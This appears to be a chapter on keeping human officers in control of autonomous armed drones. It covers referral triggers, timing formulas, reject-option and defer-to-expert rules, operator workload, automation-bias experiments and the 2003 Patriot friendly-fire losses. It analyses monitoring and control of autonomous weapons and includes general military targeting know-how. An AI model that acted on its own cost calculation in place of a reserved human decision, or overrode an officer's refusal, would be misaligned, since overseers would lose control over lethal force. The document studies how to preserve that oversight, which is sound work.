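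Civil aviation law makes aircraft operators strictly liable for deaths and injuries, so victims can be compensated without anyone being found at fault. The Law Commission expects this to continue to work for remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft. A state could compensate the family in the barn on the same basis. Strict liability would not satisfy Sparrow, because he was concerned with whether someone is morally responsible for the deaths.

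The gap is also narrower than it first appears, because a court will often convict nobody when a careful human crew kills civilians through an honest mistake. Machines make a clearer difference in cases like that of the surrendering soldiers, where a person would have had to choose to commit the crime, but the machine did the same thing without anyone intending it.

The traceability rule is hardest to apply to the two aircraft that together destroyed the lorry full of pipes. An enquiry could name the officer behind each aircraft's orders, and each officer could show that their order was reasonable. The enquiry would then have to ask who was supposed to read the two orders together, and might find that nobody had been given that job.

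## When to refer a decision, and how early

An aircraft that refers a decision only after it has run out of permitted actions may leave too little time for anyone to answer. If it refers everything, the officer will be busy with trivial questions when an important one arrives. Planners therefore have to settle before the flight which conditions require the aircraft to refer a decision, and how late a referral can come and still be useful.

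### Five triggers

In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie wants a system to refer an action and its justification to the human leader if the predicted effect is in doubt or would exceed a preset limit, as a junior member of a human team would. No leader could query every decision, so he suggests building triggers into each node that alert the leader before defined types of critical action.

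Planners can use five triggers:

| Trigger | What the software checks | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is reserved | A list of decisions that a person must take | Releasing a missile |
| The action exceeds authorized power | The node's permitted actions and limits | Following the truck over the border |
| Confidence is below a threshold | The score from the recognition software | A launch rail at 60% when the order requires 90% |
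| The situation lies outside what was tested | The conditions and images that the testers used | Snow on the road, or an unfamiliar type of vehicle |
| Predicted harm passes a limit | The casualty estimate | One or more people expected inside the missile's radius |

Fixed software can check a list to see whether a decision is reserved for people or exceeds the machine's authority, and it can often do so early. When the aircraft starts following a truck suspected of being a launcher, its order shows that a strike would need approval, so the aircraft can alert the approving officer then, well before anyone has identified the truck.

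The other triggers depend on estimates. Gillespie expects that AI will be needed to decide when to refer an uncertain case, and that it will work mostly with uncertain data. He keeps learning software out of a node's final check, but it would still influence which cases a person sees. Planners therefore have good reason to set a fixed trigger that refers the most serious actions to a person, whatever the confidence score.

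The software needs a rule for missing estimates. When the truck stopped beside the barn, the camera showed nobody and the software had no estimate of how many people were inside. If the software treats a missing estimate as zero, the harm trigger will not operate in such cases. Treating a missing estimate as above the limit is safer.

Engineers who build robots for homes and factories use similar triggers. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, recommends basing handovers on explicit signals from the running software rather than on ad hoc judgement. These include the model's uncertainty about its next step, a situation unlike any in the demonstrations it learned from, and the task's estimated risk. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) matches the response to the severity of the problem. Slight uncertainty may call only for another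 look or a lower speed, whereas the loss of a safety-critical sensor may require an immediate fallback. Another look is often the best first step for an aircraft too. It takes time, but a new angle may settle the question without taking up anyone's attention.

### Uncertain cases and unfamiliar ones

Low confidence and an untested situation need separate triggers for referral, because software can be highly confident in situations it has never encountered. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of programs that can decline to answer, calls the two cases ambiguity and novelty.

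A case is ambiguous when a program cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart. From 5,000 metres, a lorry full of pipes and a rocket launcher may look the same. More training pictures may not help, because the feature that distinguishes the two vehicles may not be visible from that height.

An input is novel when it differs greatly from the training data. The designers may never have collected such a case, a sensor may have broken, or the surroundings may have changed since training. Someone may also have designed the input to mislead the program, which matters in war. In Directive 3000.09, the DoD (2023) calls for sufficient confidence that weapons will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. For example, if a rocket crew learns that the software looks for launch rails, the crew will probably cover the rails.

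Suppose a program can label a vehicle only as a launcher or a lorry. It has to divide its confidence between these two labels, so it might label a fire engine with a ladder as a launcher with 97% confidence, and a confidence threshold would accept that label. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before the main program processes it. Engineers can add such a filter to an existing program and can see why it rejected an input. But the filter cannot use the main program's output, so it is typically useful only for detecting novel inputs. A check that uses that output can also detect ambiguous inputs, though how well it works depends heavily on the confidence score.

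Confidence scores can be poor guides. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. The score was informative on school mathematics problems, but on medical examination questions accuracy barely changed with the score until all 20 answers agreed. Even then, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. These models answered text questions rather than recognising vehicles, but the same problem could affect an order that specifies "90% confidence". That figure means little until someone has checked, on images like those from the valley, how often the software is right when it reports 90%.

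Operating conditions can also trigger a referral. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the wording of the American directive allows for environmental limits. For instance, designers could require the aircraft to refer the decision to a person before any attack in thick fog.

### The latest useful moment

A referral has to leave time for everything that follows it:

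Latest referral time = deadline − (link delays + time to understand + time to decide + time for the action to take effect + margin)

The deadline is the moment by which the action must have had its effect, such as the earliest time at which the truck could fire. All times count from the moment when the aircraft first detects the problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the deadline is 180 seconds away. The link takes 2 seconds in each direction, the officer needs 45 seconds to understand the situation and 40 to decide, the missile needs 30 seconds to reach the truck, and the planners want a margin of 20. These add up to 139 seconds, so the aircraft must refer the decision within 41 seconds:

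| Step | Duration in seconds | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft refers the decision | – | 41 |
| Message reaches the officer | 2 | 43 |
| Officer understands the situation | 45 | 88 |
| Officer decides | 40 | 128 |
| Answer reaches the aircraft | 2 | 130 |
| Missile reaches the truck | 30 | 160 |
| Margin | 20 | 180 |

If the deadline were only 100 seconds away, even an immediate referral would leave too little time. People would have to decide before the flight by setting limits and a fail-safe action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* divides decisions similarly for robots, leaving fast physical hazards such as collisions to automatic protection and giving people the high-consequence decisions they have time to make.

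Nuclear safety analysts make much the same calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method in which they start with the time between a reactor shutting down and the outcome they want to prevent. To find the margin, they subtract the delay before a warning sign reaches the operators, the time to diagnose the problem and the time to carry out the response.

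The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on what operators must do by hand during a fire calls for timed demonstrations in which people perform the actions, as far as possible. Planners for unmanned aircraft could do the same, timing real officers with real messages on a shift when other aircraft also need attention.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews how drivers resume control from a car that has been driving itself. It makes a useful distinction between the "time budget", which runs from the car's request until its automated system disengages, and the driver's takeover time, which is the minimum the budget must cover. The review measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. An officer's first input may be to open the message, well before making any judgement about a barn. A planner who used takeover times from driving studies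 would therefore set the latest referral far too late.

Averages are also misleading here. Suppose officers take 85 seconds on average to understand and decide, and their times follow a bell curve. A margin of 20 seconds is enough for them to answer in time in about 91% of cases if the standard deviation is 15 seconds, but in only about 70% if it is 38 seconds. The 45 and 40 seconds in the formula should therefore be times that slower officers can meet.

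### Referring before the picture is complete

Now suppose the recognition software needs 60 seconds to identify the truck. The latest referral time is 41 seconds, so the aircraft must refer the decision before the software has a result. If the aircraft waited for the result, the missile would reach the truck at 179 seconds, leaving one second of the 20-second margin.

An early referral lets the officer and the software work at the same time. The officer receives the message at 43 seconds and studies the map, the barn and the rules of engagement while the software works on the identification. The result arrives at 62 seconds, 26 seconds before the time set aside for deciding begins. The first message has to mark the identification as provisional and state when the result is due, because otherwise the officer may mistake a first guess for the final result.

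Early referral has drawbacks. Some referrals will prove unnecessary, as when the software would have identified a water tanker by itself 19 seconds later. An officer who has spent those seconds preparing to approve a strike may also give too little weight to a result that counts against it.

To save more time, the officer could give a conditional approval, such as "Approved if the identification reaches 95%." The aircraft could then act as soon as the result came in, but the last step would depend entirely on the software's score, and the officer would have approved an attack without seeing the evidence for it. If orders reserve the decision for a person, this comes close to handing it back to the machine. A conditional refusal, such as "Do not strike if anyone leaves the barn," carries much less risk because it only narrows what the aircraft may do.

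If a strike isn't possible in the time left, the aircraft could refer a smaller decision that the crew can make quickly, such as whether to warn the town or call in another aircraft with a better view of the road. Neither action requires anyone to be certain about the truck.

### Chow's reject option

The formula gives the latest useful moment for a referral, but not whether the referral is worthwhile. Engineers have studied that question since the 1950s, when they began to build machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a problem of statistical inference and assigned a loss to errors, to correct readings and to rejections, in which the machine declined to name the character. The best system had the lowest expected loss.

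Suppose a correct answer carries no loss, an error carries a loss of E and a rejection carries a loss of R. If the machine's best answer has a probability p of being right, using it has an expected loss of (1 − p)E. The machine should reject the case when this is more than R, that is, when p is below 1 − R/E. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule with the loss from an error set at 1, and allows the loss from a rejection to vary from case to case. For example, asking for help might do little harm on a quiet night but a lot during an attack.

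If a rejection, where the software declines to answer, is a fifth as bad as an error, the software should answer only when the probability that it is right is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this threshold to show that the software doesn't need an exact probability. It only has to establish whether the probability is above 80%, because it gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%. With two possible answers, a rejection that is more than half as bad as an error is never worthwhile, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time.

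The two ways of misidentifying a truck usually differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that, on a single scale of harm, treating a farm lorry as a launcher scores 1,000, treating a launcher as a lorry scores 100, and asking a person scores 5. The software should then classify a truck as a launcher without asking only if the probability that it is one is at least 99.5%, but for a lorry 95% is enough.

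Such precise thresholds may be less reliable than they look. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The 2018 paper also describes a method that minimises cost while capping the share of rejected cases. This would suit a crew that can answer only a limited number of questions an hour.

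### Learning to defer

Chow's rule penalizes rejection but doesn't account for who handles the rejected case or how well. A newer approach, learning to defer, also accounts for the person who will answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) develops a method for training a model that either answers or passes the case to an expert, and that adapts to the expert's strengths. Its example of current practice is online moderation, in which an algorithm filters out the obvious material and human moderators screen the rest.

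The best cases to refer are those where the person is enough better than the machine to justify the time and effort of asking. These are not always the cases where the machine does worst. If dust hides the truck so well that the officer and the software would each be wrong 30% of the time, referring the decision takes up the officer's time without making an error less likely.

In a hypothetical example of the rule, the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the person in 1%. An error carries a penalty of 1,000, and asking the person carries a penalty of 5.

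- If the machine acts alone, the expected cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.
- If it asks, the expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000 + 5 = 15, so asking is better.
- If there is also a 30% chance that the answer comes late, and a late answer costs 40, asking costs 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 27. Acting alone is now better.

The last figure assumes that the loss from a late answer is added to the other losses. If late answers go unused, the person's errors matter in only 70% of cases and the loss from asking is 24, which is still more than 20. Under the first assumption, asking is worthwhile as long as fewer than one in eight answers is late. Faster replies can therefore make asking worthwhile even if the crew's accuracy stays the same.

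The machine's error rate can also vary widely between cases. Its 2% average might come from 900 easy cases in every 1,000, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 100 hard ones, with an error rate of 15.5%. If the person is wrong in 1% of both kinds and answers on time, the best policy is to refer only the hard cases. The average loss is then 6 per decision, compared with 15 if the machine refers everything and 20 if it refers nothing. Most of the benefit comes from telling hard cases from easy ones, which again depends on how good the confidence score is.

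Several people might be able to answer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes a model that can choose among several experts, human or machine, each with its own cost. In the valley, the aircraft could send a doubtful picture to an image analyst and leave the approving officer free. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) goes further by separating asking an expert from adopting the expert's answer. A system consults the expert when the expected improvement exceeds the fee, and may then correct the answer before using it. Correcting an analyst's opinion that a rail is 4 metres long is reasonable, but correcting an officer's refusal to approve a strike would be intolerable, because the refusal is an order and the aircraft has no authority to change it.

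Saketos and colleagues add the queue of cases already waiting for an expert. Each new referral delays the later ones, and the loss from this delay rises as the queue grows. The machine refers a case only if the expected loss from its own error is higher. The machine gets feedback only on the cases it refers, so if it overestimates its accuracy early on, it stops referring cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. To avoid this, their method starts from a pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy and relaxes it as the expert's answers come in.

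In simulations with the medical questions, a rule that took the confidence scores at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the paper's method. The simulated experts were always right, whereas real officers make mistakes. The same gap in feedback would exist in the valley. If the aircraft removes lorries from its search without referring any of them, nobody will learn how many were launchers unless someone checks a sample.

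### Why the rule cannot settle reserved decisions

When late answers raised the penalty for asking to 27, the machine would act alone under the rule. If orders reserve the decision to release a missile for a person, the crew cannot follow the rule. They can look for a faster way to reach the officer, or the aircraft can hold fire.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes a human in the loop as "a necessary link in the causal decision chain", whereas a human on the loop controls, from outside, a process that otherwise runs without them. A cost rule treats everyone as a human on the loop, whose value lies in the errors they prevent. That may be fair for an analyst who checks labels. But when an order requires an officer's approval, the approval is part of the decision, and without it nobody has authorized the strike, even if the machine would have chosen correctly.

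The same crew can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another, so an order has to state precisely which decision is reserved for a person. For example, "the approving officer authorizes each weapon release" is clearer than "a person controls the aircraft," which could describe either arrangement.

The rule also needs error rates, and people can count errors only if they agree on what an error is. There is no agreed way to check whether expected civilian harm was excessive, so a 1% error rate for that judgement would have no clear meaning.

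The penalties assigned to errors, asking and late answers are judgements too. If the error rate is 2% when the machine acts alone and 1% when it asks, asking prevents one error in every hundred cases, so it is worth its penalty of 5 only if the penalty for an error is more than 500. If someone sets the penalty for an error at 400 instead of 1,000, the expected penalty is 8 for acting alone and 9 for asking, and the machine stops asking. The 40 for a late answer might stand for rockets landing on the town, and many people would call that far too low. Whoever chooses these numbers decides whether the machine refers the case to a person, much as whoever sets the weight on each casualty in Omand's scheme decides whether the machine attacks.

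The queue makes this worse because, in the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the machine accepts less reliable answers of its own as the expert gets busier. When the queue is full, the machine can't refer anything, so its own answer stands. This is a sensible way to share an expert's time on routine help desk questions, but over the valley it would make the safety of the people in the barn depend on how many other messages the officer had that morning. If the queue is full when a reserved decision comes up, the aircraft must not fire.

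An aircraft whose orders require an officer's approval isn't entitled to act on its own calculation, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the officer. If insisting on approval would therefore lead to more deaths, the people with authority to write orders would have to consider changing the order. Below the level of decisions that need approval, the cost rule can still help planners decide when an aircraft should take another look, which analyst should receive a doubtful picture, and how many officers a shift needs.

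### The price of false referrals

A machine that handles a lot of routine decisions can send people many unnecessary questions, even if its trigger is quite accurate. Referring whenever there is any doubt may therefore not be the safest policy.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 decisions need a person, and the trigger detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it will make 9.5 necessary referrals and 49.5 unnecessary ones, so only about 16% of referrals are needed. An officer who has dismissed five false referrals in a row may be too quick to dismiss the sixth. Gillespie holds that people will keep trusting the system only if the rate of false alarms stays low.

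If the false alarm rate falls to 1%, only 9.9 referrals are unnecessary, and about half of all referrals are needed. Raising the detection rate can lower this share. If designers lower the threshold so that the trigger detects 99% of the important cases but wrongly flags 10% of the others, only 9% of referrals are needed.

False referrals also delay the necessary ones. The simplest model of such a delay is the M/M/1 queue, in which questions arrive at random, one person answers them in turn, and the time for each answer varies randomly around an average. If λ referrals arrive each hour and the officer can answer μ an hour, the mean wait before the officer starts on a question is λ/(μ(μ − λ)) hours. At an illustrative 90 seconds per answer, μ is 40:

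| Referrals an hour | Share of the officer's time in use | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 35 | 88% | 10.5 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |

When referrals triple to 30 an hour, the wait becomes nine times as long. The officer is still idle a quarter of the time, so a commander who looks only at total workload might see no problem.

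The timing formula has to include the wait as well as the link delays. In the earlier example, the aircraft had 41 seconds to refer the decision. A mean wait of 30 seconds reduces that to 11 seconds. If the mean wait were 4.5 minutes, the aircraft would have to refer the decision nearly four minutes before it detected the problem.

At that rate, the officer is free for three-quarters of referrals and the rest wait two minutes on average, so the 30-second average understates the delay for those that have to wait. Even if the aircraft refers the decision immediately, about 18% of its referrals will wait longer than 41 seconds. At 30 referrals an hour, about two-thirds will. Real waits would probably be longer than the model predicts, because referrals tend to come in bursts when fighting starts.

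A crew's place in the table depends largely on the false alarm rate. If the aircraft under one officer together make 500 such decisions an hour, a 5% false alarm rate produces about 30 referrals an hour, and a 1% rate about 10. At 30 referrals an hour, adding a second officer with the same authority to share the queue would cut the mean wait from 4.5 minutes to about 15 seconds. Sorting the queue by deadline would shorten the wait for urgent cases but lengthen it for the others.

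Improving the trigger is cheaper than adding an officer, but a stricter trigger usually misses more necessary referrals. Suppose that cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% also reduces detection from 95% to 80%. If five of the aircraft's 500 decisions an hour need referral, it would then miss one every hour instead of one every four hours. The officer's queue would be short, but it would not show which decisions the aircraft had failed to refer.

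## Whether the person can decide when asked

The timing example assumed 45 seconds for the officer to understand the truck and the barn and another 40 to decide. An officer who is also watching five other aircraft, or who has had nothing to do for an hour, may need much longer. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends may answer on time without judging whether the recommendation is right. Researchers have studied these problems for decades, mostly in simulators and mostly with civilians.

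### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Engineers estimate the number with a measure called fan-out (FO). It compares neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle can run before its performance drops too far, with interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to put it right:

FO = NT/IT + 1

If each aircraft can run for 9 minutes unattended and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can supervise 10. This assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and never has two to deal with together. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

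FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 2 minutes, the same operator can supervise only 4 aircraft.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation in which each operator supervised four highly autonomous aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, while the operator replanned routes when something changed and gave the commands to arm and fire. Waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not notice when an aircraft needed them. In the most automated version, the software acted unless the operator vetoed its decision, which should have removed most of the queue, but unnoticed problems still cut capacity by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many aircraft a person could handle in practice.

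Other teams have arrived at very different numbers. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, collected several of them:

| What one person supervised | Number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Up to 12 | The missiles flew and navigated by themselves |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Up to 8 | The munitions shared out tasks among themselves, which none in service could yet do |
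| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | About 5 | An estimate that allowed for the pace of the mission |
| Small reconnaissance aircraft | 2 | The operator handled both flight and camera, with reliable automation |

The number of machines one person can supervise rises as the machines need less from that person, but it is a poor guide to how many attacks the person can judge. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the software enabled the fire button only when preset rules of engagement allowed an attack, so nobody had to decide whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. An operator who can keep twelve missiles on course may be unable to assess two possible targets at the same time.

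More recent trials have involved far larger groups. According to *GURU* (2026), the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. In its field trials, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Outside such trials, American civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, and DARPA reported in 2019 that military unmanned aircraft needed at least one operator each.

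The person may also be flying an aircraft, since several air forces plan to have fighter pilots direct drones that fly alongside them. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a commentary on these plans, warns that if a drone quickly presents a list of targets, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly included in it. Nobody has reported this happening with such drones, but the concern is reasonable, since the operators in the simulations had no aircraft of their own to fly.

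### Regaining the picture after a quiet spell

Cummings and Mitchell note that operators lose awareness when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded, and may then take seconds to minutes to realise that a vehicle needs attention. A referral with an alarm shortens that delay, but it does not give the officer the understanding that would have come from watching the valley all morning.

Studies of drivers give some idea of how long people take to regain control from a machine. In a driving simulator, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds had an automated car hand back control either at fixed intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. They reported in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that in both cases drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

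But steering is a practised skill and the road ahead is in plain view, whereas the officer has to work out where the truck has come from, what the rules of engagement allow and who might be in the barn. If this took 90 seconds instead of 45, the steps in the timing example would total 184 seconds, and even an immediate referral would miss the 180-second deadline.

### Accepting the machine's advice

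Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the best-known experiments on it, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). On a simulated flight task, people without a computer aid monitored the instruments better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission). They also followed wrong advice that contradicted both their training and instruments that were always right (errors of commission).

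Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that AI recommendations had a strong effect on decisions in simulated drone strikes. In their first experiment, 135 participants each completed 12 trials. In each trial, they saw eight images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile.

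When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance. Participants who changed their minds had been less confident initially. The task tested memory, and participants could not check who was right once the symbol had gone. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to model real military targeting.

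Military trainees did much better on a task that let them check the advice they were given. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) designed the task for a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They then received either no advice or advice supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and those who received advice could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

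Adults with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow the machine. That isn't always a mistake, since the average participant got only 2.65 out of 5 right in practice rounds with no time limit, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to consider advice.

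In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

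The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. They suggest military training explains it but acknowledge they cannot prove this. The civilians had taken part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

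However, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when they were told it was still being tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the advice was equally unreliable either way. An armed force that overstates the reliability of its software could therefore mislead even careful officers.

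The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. An officer who never hears about a launcher because the software missed it would make that kind of error.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same share as the civilians. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The trial totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include rounds where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

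Expertise and real stakes seem to reduce automation bias elsewhere too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their normal work found weaker bias or none. However, Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that people defer to automated systems more readily under the stress typical of war.

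Asking people whether they defer to a machine is a poor test, because they cannot report an influence they have not noticed. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong.

The gap between 58% in the drone task and 8% among the cadets could come from the participants, the robot or the difficulty of the task, among other things. The most useful possible explanation for a designer is that the cadets could compare the advice with a picture and a guide. An officer who sees "launch rail: 92%" in a referral, but not the rail itself, is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

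### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. They hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* identified the Tornado's crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

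The Patriot began as a defence against aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) noted that the Pentagon had since spent $3 billion improving its performance against ballistic missiles. In Iraq, the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but they had no general air defence task. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

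The crews could not see the aircraft itself and relied on a screen where, according to MIT Technology Review, icons represented the computer's conclusions. The system also sent a coded radio challenge known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but it received no valid answer from the Tornado. A crew that doubted the icon would have needed other information to check it against, and the batteries had little.

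Accounts differ slightly on how long the crews had to decide. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution. The British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. The figures may measure different periods. Either would be very little time for a crew with confusing displays and poor links to other units.

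The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed much more than the crews. It found that the IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that batteries received so little information from other radars that one could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

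That method would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, almost as many as the real missiles. A "missile" icon was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked, for the same reason that a flagged truck in the valley was probably not a launcher.

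The British inquiry added that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and not taught them to recognise false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues treat the shootings as a case of automation bias. That is partly right, but the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. As Kahn and colleagues point out, when senior officers write procedures that require people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers, not with a bias in the operator.

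Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. Much stricter rules of engagement would have prevented many possible mistakes, but they would not necessarily have saved the Tornado. The battery's crew believed a missile was attacking their radar, and orders to hold fire normally make an exception for self-defence.

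The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine threatening missiles and probably destroyed every one. A slower procedure might have saved three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through in another attack.

### Target lists in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use an AI platform called Avengers to search video from drones and cameras for Russian equipment and troops. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that it can identify up to 12,000 such targets a week. The software does not fire weapons, and people validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. Ukrainian officials say the platform filters information for human judgement and does not replace it.

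The rest of the argument is commentary. The article discusses whether tired analysts approve recommendations they cannot properly review. It concludes that human oversight in Ukraine is eroding, but gives no review times, staffing levels or error rates.

The weekly total alone does not show that reviewers are overloaded. Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If each review took 90 seconds, the work would occupy two people for about 90% of their time, or four for about 45%. Two people would have a long queue and any burst of reports would overwhelm them, while ten would each have a good deal of time to think. If a proper review took 10 minutes, at least 12 people would have to be on duty at all times, working without breaks.

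There is reason to expect staff shortages, since the article reports that many front-line units have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. But the people who validate Avengers' targets may work away from the front.

The article also claims that observers have already seen rubber-stamping in Gaza. According to early reports, Israeli officers had only seconds to assess each person named by Lavender, a system that searches data for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, citing later reporting that the outcome reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the main decision before any individual review, and raising the required confidence would have changed more than giving reviewers more time.

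Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people using the US Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps to identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller team may be more efficient, but it lacks most of the people who might have noticed a mistake, and a count of targets processed would not show how many mistakes it let through.

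### Which remedies have support

Showing the machine's reasoning has the most experimental support. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when they could see more of the reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same benefit for people managing uninhabited vehicles, but found that information about the machine's confidence did not help. A referral should therefore show the picture of the launch rail and explain why the machine rejected an attack from the north, but the 92% confidence score may add little.

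*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit, or found that people became more inclined to agree with the machine. A fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested displays of the machine's goals, reasons and predicted outcomes, so the case for showing rejected options is an inference from those results.

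Good indirect evidence supports limiting the number of referrals. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. An officer who takes 90 seconds to answer each referral is busy 70% of the time at 28 referrals an hour. A commander could set the limit there, or lower if the officer has other duties.

The alternative is to let the machine act unless the officer objects, which means fewer questions but treats silence as consent. The studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed give conflicting results on which works better. One team found that operators of up to four aircraft performed best when they had to approve each action. Other experiments found that performance can fall sharply when operators must approve each action and their workload grows. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues consider giving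 operators only a veto useful for scheduling but dangerous for command and control. Approval for each strike is therefore worth keeping, provided the commander also limits how many aircraft can request it.

Keeping within such a limit requires knowing how busy the officer is. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a model that predicts overload as conditions change. The control station could use this prediction to send the next referral to a second officer. Only showing the first officer another warning light would add to the overload.

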